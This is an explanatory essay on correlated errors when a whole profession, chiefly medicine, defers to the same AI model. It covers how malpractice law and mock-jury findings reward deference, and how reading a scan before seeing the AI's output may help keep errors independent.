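# Correlated errors when an entire profession defers to the same AI model

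## What it means for a profession to share one model's errors

Doctors, lawyers, engineers and accountants make mistakes, and their professions mostly rely on other members to catch them. A patient asks for a second opinion, a senior colleague reviews a file, and an expert witness tells a court what a competent practitioner would have done. These checks work only if the second person does not repeat the first person's mistake. When most of a profession consults the same few AI products, a flaw in one product can cause the same mistake in thousands of cases, and the person checking the work may use that product too.

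Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when people make all or most decisions of one type with the same algorithm. The opposite is polyculture, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms or their own judgment. One risk of monoculture is that a single flaw affects everyone at once, as one blight can destroy a whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shared failure. Decision-makers who converge on one algorithm can do worse as a group even when that algorithm is more accurate than anything each would have used alone.

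Most of the research on professionals concerns medicine. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau gave an early warning of a "diagnostic monoculture", in which medicine and the courts both settle on one mechanized way of diagnosing a given kind of illness. They expected malpractice law to help bring this about.

### The terms

The standard of care is the level of skill and caution the law requires of a professional, and falling below it is negligence. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that lawyers use the phrase for both the benchmark (a reasonably competent doctor) and the particular acts it requires. The acts change while the benchmark stays the same. American courts, for instance, soon came to expect an X-ray for a suspected fracture. Consulting an AI could become part of the standard of care in the same way, without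 a change to the benchmark.

Under a custom-based standard of care, doctors are judged against custom, meaning what members of their profession ordinarily do. A doctor who did what most colleagues do therefore has a good defense, while one who did something else has to explain why. The United States is moving away from using custom alone as the standard. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law carry weight with judges, finalized a summary for medical malpractice that makes the standard "informed, but not determined" by custom, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a page of notes to a law casebook.

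Deference means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own judgment. A doctor who reaches the same answer alone, before seeing the AI's, has not deferred. Deference can be reasonable, since a doctor who is wrong twice as often as the AI would do well to follow it. Automation bias is a narrower failing, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Two people's errors are independent if one person's mistake on a case does not make the other's more likely. They are correlated if the mistakes fall on the same cases more often than independence would predict. Whether errors are correlated is a separate question from how many there are. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates.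 If all three reject the same two, those two are rejected by every company. If the three pairs don't overlap, nobody is shut out. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so a company that audits only its own accuracy can't tell which case it is in.

### Twenty presentations of one disease

Suppose 10,000 patients have a disease with twenty equally common presentations, 500 patients for each. Unaided doctors miss each presentation 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model always misses one presentation and never misses the other nineteen, and doctors who use it always follow it. Each patient sees two doctors, and the disease goes undiagnosed only if both miss it.

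| Who reads the case | Missed by the first doctor | Missed by both doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Two unaided doctors | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Two doctors who follow the model | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| An unaided doctor, then one who follows the model | 1,000 (10%) | 50 (0.5%) |

The model is clearly more accurate than a single unaided doctor, and a hospital that measured accuracy in the usual way would be right to report an improvement. But when two doctors read each case, they miss 500 patients if they both rely on the model and 100 if they work unaided. All 500 have the same presentation. An unaided doctor would have caught nine in ten of them, but any of them could visit ten doctors who use the model and be told each time that nothing is wrong.

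The best of the three arrangements, in the bottom row, includes the model alongside a doctor who has not seen its answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same two error rates to show the general effect of overlap. Two readers who err on 10% and 5% of cases will both be wrong on 0.5% if their errors are independent and on 5% if the overlap is complete, a tenfold range with no change in either reader's accuracy. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) therefore advises hospitals to judge a clinical AI both by how often it is right and by whether its failures overlap with those of their own clinicians.

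### The errors professionals already share

The example makes unaided doctors look better than they are, because real doctors do not err independently. This is the main objection to the worry about shared models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people already make correlated errors because they share a culture, a set of biases and much of their information. Hiring managers tend to overrate good-looking candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Doctors learn from similar textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so most of them can miss a presentation that the guidelines overlook, even without AI.

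Suppose instead that the doctors' 10% comes entirely from two presentations that every doctor misses. A second doctor then catches none of the first doctor's misses, so 1,000 patients stay undiagnosed however many doctors look, compared with 500 under the model. The two systems break even when a second unaided doctor would repeat half of the first one's misses, because half of 10% is the model's 5%. Universal deference makes the two-doctor system worse if doctors repeat less than half of each other's misses, and better if they repeat more.

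Studies of actual professionals put them somewhere between the extremes, without fixing where:

- Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that pooling independent diagnoses beat individual physicians with groups as small as two. So second opinions do carry information.
- He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had medical trainees read lung scans. Without AI, simulated panels of three, deciding by majority, got 70.5% of the scans right. They would have reached 75.6% if the trainees' errors had been independent.
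- Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, pooled the diagnoses that British family doctors gave to actors playing patients. Taking the group's most common answer lowered accuracy in 5 of 12 cases, mostly the harder ones. On a case where most doctors are wrong in the same way, adding doctors only entrenches the mistake.
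- On a set of skin images, Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists succeeded and failed together more than the AI models did.

The fair comparison, then, is with the professionals we have, whose errors already overlap, and AI does not necessarily increase that overlap. In the lung-scan experiment, the panels fell short of what independent errors would give by 5.1 percentage points without AI advice, but by only 2.3 when trainees had it while diagnosing, though all of them consulted the same system. The trainees also went against the system in about two thirds of the cases it got wrong, rather than always deferring as in the example. Blanchard and colleagues found something similar when software showed doctors a list of possible diagnoses early in the consultation, with pooling then lowering accuracy in only 2 of 12 cases.

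Hedden and Raghavan make two other arguments about hiring, and the second applies better to medicine than the first. The first is that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Diagnosis has no such quota, so missing one patient's cancer does not free up a correct diagnosis for someone else. The second is that mistakes from a single algorithm may be easier to detect and remove than mistakes from many separate ones. In medicine, one update could correct every doctor's practice at once.

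Froomkin and colleagues, however, asked where the evidence of a flaw would come from if every doctor acted on the same wrong diagnosis. In the twenty-presentations example, unaided doctors produce records of correctly diagnosed patients with the awkward presentation, and someone can compare the model's diagnoses with those records. The records would not exist if the profession always followed the model. It seems likely that both sides are right, and that a shared flaw takes longer to find but less time to fix.

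### Same product, same underlying model, similar data

All the doctors in the example who used a model used the same one, but different systems can also share only some of their parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea of monoculture to such systems and proposed that the more parts decision-makers share, the more often they will all fail the same people.

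In the simplest case, everyone in the profession uses the same AI product. Their answers may still differ. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, as Amoei and colleagues note, and their accuracy shifts when someone reorders the same clinical facts. A colleague's separate query might therefore catch a random error, but the colleague's model will have the same gaps in what it learned.

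Professionals may also use different products that vendors have built on the same general AI model. Two hospitals may buy from competing vendors and get the same model under different names. It is unclear how much this adds to shared errors. Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect on an image model and a language model of the time and found mixed results, which depended on how developers adapted the shared model to each task. Adding a small trained layer on top produced more shared failures than retraining the model itself.

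Buyers may also be unable to tell whether models from different companies make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The loosest form of sharing is between different models that different companies trained on similar data. One would hope for real independence at this level. Kim and colleagues looked at 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the one in three that random guessing among the wrong options would give. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models agreed more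 too, even across companies, which is awkward for anyone who expects better products to solve the problem. (The measure says how alike two models are once both have failed. It does not say how often both fail.)

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false statements and measured how often both were wrong. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states. With that method, the share of false statements that both accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

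*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* includes a question about which human chromosome is the smallest. The correct answer is 21, and every model that got it wrong answered 22. The researchers call their inference exploratory because it rests on five questions, but a doctor who checked that wrong answer with a second model could well have been reassured.

### The claim as a chain of five links

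The claim that a profession could come to share one model's errors has five steps, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Law rewards common practice. If most colleagues use an AI, then using it and following it becomes the safe course for a professional who fears a lawsuit. Froomkin and colleagues go further and argue that malpractice law will require doctors to use a system once it is demonstrably better than they are, and will punish those who override it. Berz disagrees: the law asks what a human decision-maker could reasonably grasp and act on, and a better average score does not settle that. The evidence is legal doctrine, along with experiments on mock jurors. Doctrine shows what a court may decide, which is some distance from what doctors believe a court will decide. The chain could survive without this link, since low prices alone might drive everyone to the same machine.

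2. Practice converges on a few products. Records of use bear on this: surveys, sales figures, logs. They can show how many professionals open a product, and they are silent on what happens next. There is an economic reason to expect concentration, which Froomkin and colleagues set out. Building a diagnostic system costs a great deal, each further diagnosis costs very little, and firms guard the data that a rival would need.

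3. Professionals defer. Researchers test this by planting wrong advice and counting who takes it. In one randomized trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Such experiments are good at showing that advice causes errors. They are weaker on how often it does so on an ordinary working day, when most of the advice may be right.

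4. The products' errors coincide. If everyone uses one product this is close to automatic. With several products it becomes an empirical matter, which researchers study by giving many models the same questions, and the mathematics of joint failure then says how much a given overlap costs. The weakness is that exam questions are not patients or clients.

5. Second opinions, peer review and expert testimony lose their independence. Direct evidence is hardest to get for this link, because it requires watching at least two professionals on the same case. Experiments on groups who share an AI adviser come nearest, and case records show what has happened when one flawed tool misled many people. Expert testimony deserves particular attention. Courts commonly rely on expert witnesses to establish what average competence in a field amounts to. A witness who consults the same product may see no mistake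 at all. A witness who does see it may still have to testify, truthfully, that most colleagues would have followed the product, and under a custom-based standard of care that answer goes a long way toward excusing the error.

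## How malpractice law turns common practice into a duty

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. Falling below the standard is often the hardest of these to prove. A bad outcome isn't enough, because competent doctors lose patients too, and a judge or jury can't tell without help what a competent radiologist would have seen on a scan. So each side calls expert witnesses to say what competent members of the profession do. Without such a witness, most claims against professionals fail.

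In ordinary negligence cases, custom is only evidence. A builder can't escape liability by showing that other builders skipped the same precaution. The custom-based standard for doctors was more favorable to them, and Froomkin and colleagues describe two things that further strengthened their defense. Under the "locality rule", courts compared doctors only with colleagues in the same or similar communities, and until late in the twentieth century those colleagues were reluctant to testify against one another. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) finds a similar reliance on expert witnesses in cases against lawyers and engineers.

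The locality rule has mostly gone, and courts now compare a specialist with specialists nationwide. This probably means that an AI product used by most of the country's radiologists could define ordinary practice everywhere, including in towns where nobody has bought it.

### What a court can do when everyone is wrong

The usual starting point is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and sailed into an Atlantic storm. Radios were not yet standard on tugboats, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." On this view, courts consider custom but decide for themselves what care requires. Hand didn't need to go that far to decide the case, because only some tugs lacked radios and he could point to owners who had done better.

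When the Supreme Court of Washington decided *Helling v. Carey* (1974), ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which can cause blindness. The court held that reasonable care required the test, whatever the profession thought, because it cost so little. *Helling* is therefore a strong American precedent for finding a doctor negligent for doing exactly what colleagues did. But lawyers criticized it heavily, and according to a commentator quoted by Froomkin and colleagues, no other court followed it directly.

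Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in that case was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraints. Doctors disagreed about whether those precautions were needed, and the defendants won. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice that the experts defend. The doctor won in *Bolitho* too, but Berz notes that courts have since used the test against doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology.

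*Bolam* affects the risk of shared errors because it protects both doctors who follow an AI and doctors who work without one, as long as a responsible group of colleagues does the same. American law has a similar defense, the "two schools of thought" doctrine, for doctors who side with a minority while experts dispute which treatment is better. It would not generally cover doctors who refuse a demonstrably better technique. These rules allow doctors to practice differently from one another, but they can't preserve that variety if everybody switches to AI for other reasons, such as price.

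In both *Hooper* and *Helling*, the court could name something better than the common practice, a radio in the first case and a pressure test in the second. The cases seem to me to show that, in practice, a judge can condemn what everyone does only if the judge can see an alternative.

Malpractice law can also keep a practice in use after the evidence for it weakens. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labor would halve deaths in labor, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions. By then monitoring was the norm (used in about 85% of American births, by one count), and Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts based on it continued. A hospital that stopped monitoring might have taken a legal risk even if the evidence supported its decision.

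### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement, a summary of the law, moves medicine closer to the ordinary rule. The standard in older case law was the "customary and proper methods" of the relevant branch of the profession, as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025). Section 5 now requires the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, published in *JAMA*, juries can in some cases override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. The restatement also endorses evidence-based guidelines but does not settle how to treat guidelines of uneven quality.

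Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, calls this a fundamental shift in the Institute's position. It is a smaller change for the courts, because about a dozen states had expressly rejected deference to medical custom by 2000, and almost half used some version of a reasonable care standard by 2009. A restatement also isn't binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it, and epocrates, in *Malpractice* (2025), expects states to adopt this one to varying degrees and at different times.

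This somewhat weakens the claim that the law rewards common practice, where there is evidence from outside the profession's habits. If a good trial shows that a product misses a certain cancer, a defendant can no longer rely on the fact that everyone used it. But the defendant's peers still decide what counts as competent. If they all use the product and think well of it, they will give much the same answer whether they are asked what is competent or what is customary.

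Moving from custom to a reasonable-care standard could even speed up convergence. In a state that defers to custom, a doctor can safely ignore a new AI until most colleagues use it. Under a reasonable-care standard, a patient can argue that the doctor should have used it earlier, just as the tugboat owners should have used radios. Froomkin and colleagues therefore expect the legal pressure to adopt AI to be strongest in states that have moved away from custom. They also cite studies finding that after states replaced a custom-based standard with a national one based on reasonableness, the use of medical innovations in those states converged on the national average. This is some of the better evidence that malpractice law changes what doctors do, although it concerns older technologies.

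### From a better machine to a machine alone

The claims about AI below are predictions based on older cases. In October 2025, an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (*The new malpractice frontier*, 2025) that AI had not been central to the claim in any documented American malpractice case.

Froomkin and colleagues make the boldest prediction, which starts from the supposition that a machine becomes better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis. By better they mean that it makes significantly fewer errors of one type (missed disease or false alarms) and no more of the other. This was mostly hypothetical in 2019, but for some tasks it no longer is. Berz cites a Microsoft system that got up to 85% of a set of case studies right, while experienced physicians got less than a quarter as many right.

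Once AI detects tumors better than doctors do, a doctor who doesn't use it and misses a tumor will struggle to defend that choice in court. Courts have adapted quickly to new medical technology before. In 1910 a Washington court held that failing to take an X-ray was not enough for a directed verdict, and by 1928 an Oregon court accepted that it could support a negligence claim. AI should spread faster than X-rays did, because a clinic can send its images to a computer elsewhere instead of buying expensive equipment. Insurers and hospitals would soon require doctors to use it.

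At this stage a doctor working with the machine may still do better than the machine alone, and if so, the pair is the standard of care. Once the doctor no longer measurably improves the results, the machine's answer is enough to meet the standard. Overriding it then becomes legally risky, because a doctor who overrides it and is wrong has departed from the more reliable method. Aviation offers a loose precedent, since a court may infer negligence from a pilot's decision to switch off the autopilot in a crisis.

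Cost pressure then weakens the review. A hospital that pays for both the machine and the old number of radiologists saves nothing, so it cuts radiologists and gives those who remain more scans to review. Their review shrinks to a basic sanity check, which would catch an absurd diagnosis but probably miss a subtle error. The doctors are still liable. Eventually either they rebel, the cost of their insurance cancels out the savings, or the machine gets good enough that hospitals drop the review.

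By the same logic, Froomkin and colleagues expect a system that is consistently better than its competitors, and not much more expensive, to become the standard of care. This step would take a profession from using AI to using one particular AI, and it is more speculative than the rest of the argument. Courts required X-rays but not a particular brand of X-ray machine, and a doctor who used a slightly worse but respectable system would have a decent defense.

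Once a machine has taken over diagnosis, a hospital that buys a sharper scanner will need new training images with correct labels, but the experts who could label them will have retired without successors. If the machine also chooses the treatment, it limits the evidence about which treatments work. A system that always recommends a drug for some cancer will produce no data on whether radiation would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could then be confident that quality was holding up or still improving, though they don't claim it must fall. They want the law to require meaningful review by a human doctor, but concede that this would be expensive and that "meaningful" is vague.

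The argument has many steps, but doctors would still share errors even if the later steps are wrong. Errors become correlated as soon as doctors are afraid to override the AI model, which happens well before anyone removes the doctors.

### Why a better average may not create a duty

Berz, writing mainly about English law, argues that a machine's statistical superiority does not create a legal duty to defer to it. A machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do worse on a particular patient, such as one with a rare condition that barely appears in the training data. To show that a doctor was negligent in not deferring, a claimant would have to show that the machine's advantage was decisive in that case, which few claimants could do.

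On this account, doctors have a duty to use an AI tool only if regulators have also approved it, an authoritative body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance for the English health service) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits to judge when it applies. They have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it.

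Berz's proposal is about how judges should reason, and no court has adopted it as a test. It would slow the shift from common practice to legal duty and would protect a doctor who overrides an opaque system for good reasons. But once the conditions hold, Berz expects doctors to use the tool by default and to justify departures with evidence, not just unease. Over time, ordinary custom may replace endorsement. Berz therefore disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues mainly about what triggers the duty. National endorsement could itself push a profession toward one product if the endorsing body recommends only one.

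For now, American malpractice law arguably makes it safest for doctors to use AI to confirm the usual treatment and to ignore it when it recommends something else. Suppose the usual treatment for a condition is drug A and an AI recommends drug B. A doctor who prescribes A is following the standard of care and probably won't be liable, even if B would have worked. A doctor who prescribes B on the AI's advice has departed from the standard and risks liability if the drug harms the patient.

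If doctors behave this way, many AI errors will have no effect, because doctors will follow the usual practice instead of a strange recommendation. They will still act on errors that agree with what they were already going to do. Errors in diagnosis are also harder to prevent than errors in treatment. A doctor can rely on custom to choose a drug for a known disease, but not to decide whether the shadow on a scan is a tumor, so there may be no safe default when the AI reports nothing.

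Avoiding AI is not a reliable way to avoid liability either. The insurance executive described a "balancing act" in which not using AI could count as negligent and relying on it too heavily as careless. Medical Economics also described focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

### Lawyers

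The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, takes a similar position on lawyers' use of generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and they must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. The opinion also states that lawyers may eventually have to use such tools to do some work competently. It is advisory ethics guidance, so breaching it isn't automatically malpractice, but a client's expert witness could well cite it.

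Some of lawyers' shared errors should be easier to expose than doctors', because a judge can look up a case that an AI has invented and recognize a bad legal argument without an expert's help, but can't read a medical scan. Subtler errors would be much harder to spot. If every lawyer's AI product failed to suggest a good argument, for example, nothing in the file would look wrong.

### Proving a mistake that everyone made

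Suppose a patient's cancer goes undiagnosed, and the defendant, the defendant's colleagues and the expert witnesses all use the product that missed it. The literature discussed here includes no reported decision on such a case, so what follows is inference from existing doctrine.

The patient can probably prove the error. The tumor grows, and a pathologist can examine it without using the product. An expert who now knows what to look for can reread the original scan, and the opposing lawyer can ask whether the expert consulted the product before forming an opinion. Negligence is harder to prove, because the patient needs to show that a competent doctor would have caught the tumor at the time, and the available competent doctors would have relied on the same answer from the product.

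One way out is to attack the custom itself. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom deserves weight because it stores up a trade's experience, and that customs around a technology as new as AI have little experience to store. The point is stronger still for a shared product. When a thousand doctors independently settle on a practice, their agreement is informative. When a thousand doctors adopt one vendor's answer, a court is closer to hearing one opinion a thousand times. In their survey of reported technology cases, Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, which suggests courts would at least listen. (They disclose that they researched and drafted the article with ChatGPT's help, so experts on the standard of care are already consulting these products.)

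To find a common practice negligent, a court would still need a safer alternative to compare it with, like the radio in *The T.J. Hooper* or the eye-pressure test in *Helling v. Carey*. For an AI model that misses a cancer, the alternative could be a rival product that catches it, a group of doctors who read scans unaided, or a guideline that calls for a second kind of test. These alternatives become scarcer as a profession converges on one model.

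Repeated errors strengthen later patients' claims. Berz points out that population-wide data showing the same failure again and again can turn an apparent freak accident into a known risk. A flaw in a shared product produces this pattern, whereas a thousand doctors' separate mistakes would not. Once the pattern is public, a doctor who keeps trusting the product on such cases has a weak defense. The first patients have a weaker claim because English courts don't impose liability for a risk that nobody was aware of at the time, and a defendant could make that argument about a flaw nobody had yet noticed.

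Seeing the pattern also requires records. In *Keefe* (2010), the court judged an employee's evidence more favorably because the employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments. Berz argues that judges could do the same when a hospital fails to keep an AI's outputs. *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012) limits this approach, because the court declined to take it where nobody had a duty to keep the missing record. The European Union's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but a missed tumor can go unnoticed for years.

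### Suing the vendor instead

The most promising response to the loop is a design-defect claim against the vendor, because it concerns the product rather than what doctors ordinarily do. If the product has a systematic fault, the vendor is a single defendant that made the same mistake in every hospital. It can't answer the claim by pointing out that all its customers trusted the product.

In the twenty-presentations example, any of the 500 patients the model missed could argue that an unaided doctor would very probably have found the disease. Froomkin and colleagues anticipate this argument from patients in a group that would have fared better with a human. The vendor would reply that its product halved the number of missed diagnoses overall, and a court would have to decide whether a product that is better on average can be defective for a minority of patients. The sources cited here include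 no ruling on this question for a diagnostic AI.

Manufacturers can face product liability claims even when a professional recommended the product or a person was supposed to supervise it. After Philips recalled millions of breathing devices in 2021 because their foam was breaking down, patients sued the company, although physicians had recommended the machines. In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million over a crash involving its Autopilot system, even though Tesla maintained that drivers had to supervise the system constantly. Both cases involved hardware and consumers, however, and the cause of a missed diagnosis is harder to trace than a defect like crumbling foam.

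According to Medical Economics, American vendors of medical AI remain in a "comparatively sheltered legal space". Courts may treat software as a service, which would keep it outside product liability. The rules on design defects differ between states and can require a lot of proof. A vendor may also argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who was then responsible for the patient. When several companies helped build one system, Berz notes, it can be unclear who controlled the risk. If two competing products fail because they share an underlying model, patients might have to sue the company that built the model, which may never have sold anything to a hospital.

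Where vendor liability does work, it gives the vendor, which can see the most errors, a reason to look for them. A hospital sees only its own missed cancers, but a vendor could compare results from all its customers and notice a presentation the model handles poorly long before any single doctor did. Liability can also discourage the vendor from recording known failures, since a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for that record first.

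## Mock-jury experiments on doctors who disagree with AI

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care, so a doctor who is thinking of overriding an AI has reason to care how jurors would view that decision. Few real cases exist, so researchers have written fictional ones and asked members of the public to judge them.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment of this type in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a CT scan, either a brain bleed, after which the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, or lung cancer, after which the patient died. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers recruited only lay people and randomly assigned each to one of five versions.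 One version involved no AI. In the others, the radiologist had an AI system that either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made errors.

The table shows the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient in four of the versions. The figures come from Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

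| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants knew its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every condition. When the radiologist dismissed a correct AI flag, the share of mock jurors siding against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI in the brain-bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the lung-cancer case. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the shares were slightly lower than with no AI, but chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.33 and p = 0.77).

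Agreeing with the AI therefore gives a radiologist little protection compared with working without one. But a radiologist whose hospital has already installed the system doesn't have that option, so the relevant comparison is between missing something the AI also missed and missing something the AI caught. That gap is 23 points for the brain bleed and 15 for the cancer.

Hindsight probably explains some of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits against radiologists, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed lesion once someone has pointed it out to them. If an AI flagged the lesion at the time, the patient's lawyer can add that it was pointed out to the radiologist too.

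### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The error rate in the table's third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI passes as clear that actually contain the abnormality. Participants who knew this rate were more forgiving of a radiologist who had missed the same abnormality as the AI. In the brain-bleed case, 34.0% of them sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% of participants when the radiologist had no AI. Perhaps a miss seems more excusable when an AI that seldom misses has also made it.

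Telling jurors the AI's error rates also helps radiologists who overrule it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who saw the error rates judged a radiologist less severely for dismissing a correct flag. False alarms are almost inevitable, and a juror who knows this can see why a radiologist might have mistaken a correct flag for a false alarm.

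A defense lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the AI's error rate in either situation, but the effects on shared errors differ. Telling jurors about false alarms makes it safer for a doctor to disagree with the AI, while telling them that misses are rare makes it safer to repeat the AI's miss. The second effect is the closest thing in this experiment to a reward for deference.

### Following bad advice

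The radiology scenarios all concern missed disease and leave out doctors who cause harm by following an AI's recommendation. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had already tested that situation in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. They excluded roughly a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the results held with everyone included.

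Each participant read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment then harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

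| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Five times the standard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Standard practice clearly mattered to these participants, since they gave the best rating to the doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose. But they rated the doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose (5.09) higher than the doctor who ignored that advice and gave the standard dose (4.55). Although the difference is small, it goes against the legal view that a doctor is safest sticking to the usual treatment when an AI suggests something else.

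The patient was harmed in every case, so the AI's advice was wrong if the doctor had accepted it and right if the doctor had rejected it. Participants were more willing to forgive a doctor who had followed bad advice than one who had rejected good advice. This is the clearest evidence that doctors receive less blame for an error when they follow the AI than when they disagree with it.

Tobia and colleagues also asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and the answers followed the same pattern. People's sense of what is reasonable seems to depend partly on what they think is common. The researchers therefore predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will strengthen as more doctors use AI. If they are right, each doctor who starts following the AI makes the next one's refusal look odder. Nobody has confirmed this with mock jurors, and none of the experiments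 described here varied how many of the doctor's colleagues follow the AI.

### How strong the push is

The brain-bleed shares give a rough estimate of how sure a doctor who cared only about liability would need to be before overriding an AI. Assume that either the doctor or the AI is right, and that a wrong decision is equally likely to lead to a lawsuit whether the doctor followed the AI or overrode it. If the chance of losing that suit is 50.0% after following the AI and 72.9% after overriding it, the doctor would override the AI when at least 59% sure that it was wrong (0.729 divided by the sum of 0.729 and 0.500). The threshold would be 50% if jurors blamed both choices equally, and it is 55% using the lung-cancer figures.

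This pressure to agree with the AI is modest. It would change only close calls, not the decision of a doctor who is confident that the AI has made a mistake. However, it moves every doctor's close calls in the same direction, so a colleague giving a second opinion would feel the same pressure. Close calls may also be where a flaw in the model first shows up, when several doctors each have a mild doubt and decide that disagreeing isn't worth the risk.

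The assumption about lawsuits is the weakest part of the calculation, because missing a cancer is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than ordering an unnecessary scan. If the AI flags something and the radiologist sees nothing, the safe course is to order the extra test. Bernstein told Bettelheim that the findings raise a concern about this sort of "defensive medicine", which adds costs and anxiety for patients. If the AI flags nothing but the radiologist suspects a tumor, the safe course is also to order the test, which means overriding the AI.

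In diagnosis, fear of liability should mostly lead doctors to repeat the AI's false alarms. It gives them much less reason to repeat its misses, and a doctor who notices something the AI missed has good reason to speak up. Doctors could still look less carefully at scans the AI has cleared, and jurors' leniency toward a shared miss when they know the error rate could encourage that a little. In treatment, fear of liability could spread any error the AI makes, because accepting its advice in the chemotherapy experiment reduced blame whether or not the advice was conventional.

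### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A second experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, suggests a way to reduce the pressure. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old with signs of a stroke has a CT scan to rule out bleeding before doctors give a drug that would make a bleed worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The doctors give the drug, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

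Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment. When the radiologist first read the scan without the AI and then read it again with the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, about the level the researchers had found when no AI was involved.

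The outcome and the final opinion were identical, so the extra reading accounts for the 22-point difference. That reading would also help keep errors independent, because the radiologist commits to a view before the AI can influence it. It is encouraging that the fear of a lawsuit here favors a practice that also helps catch shared errors.

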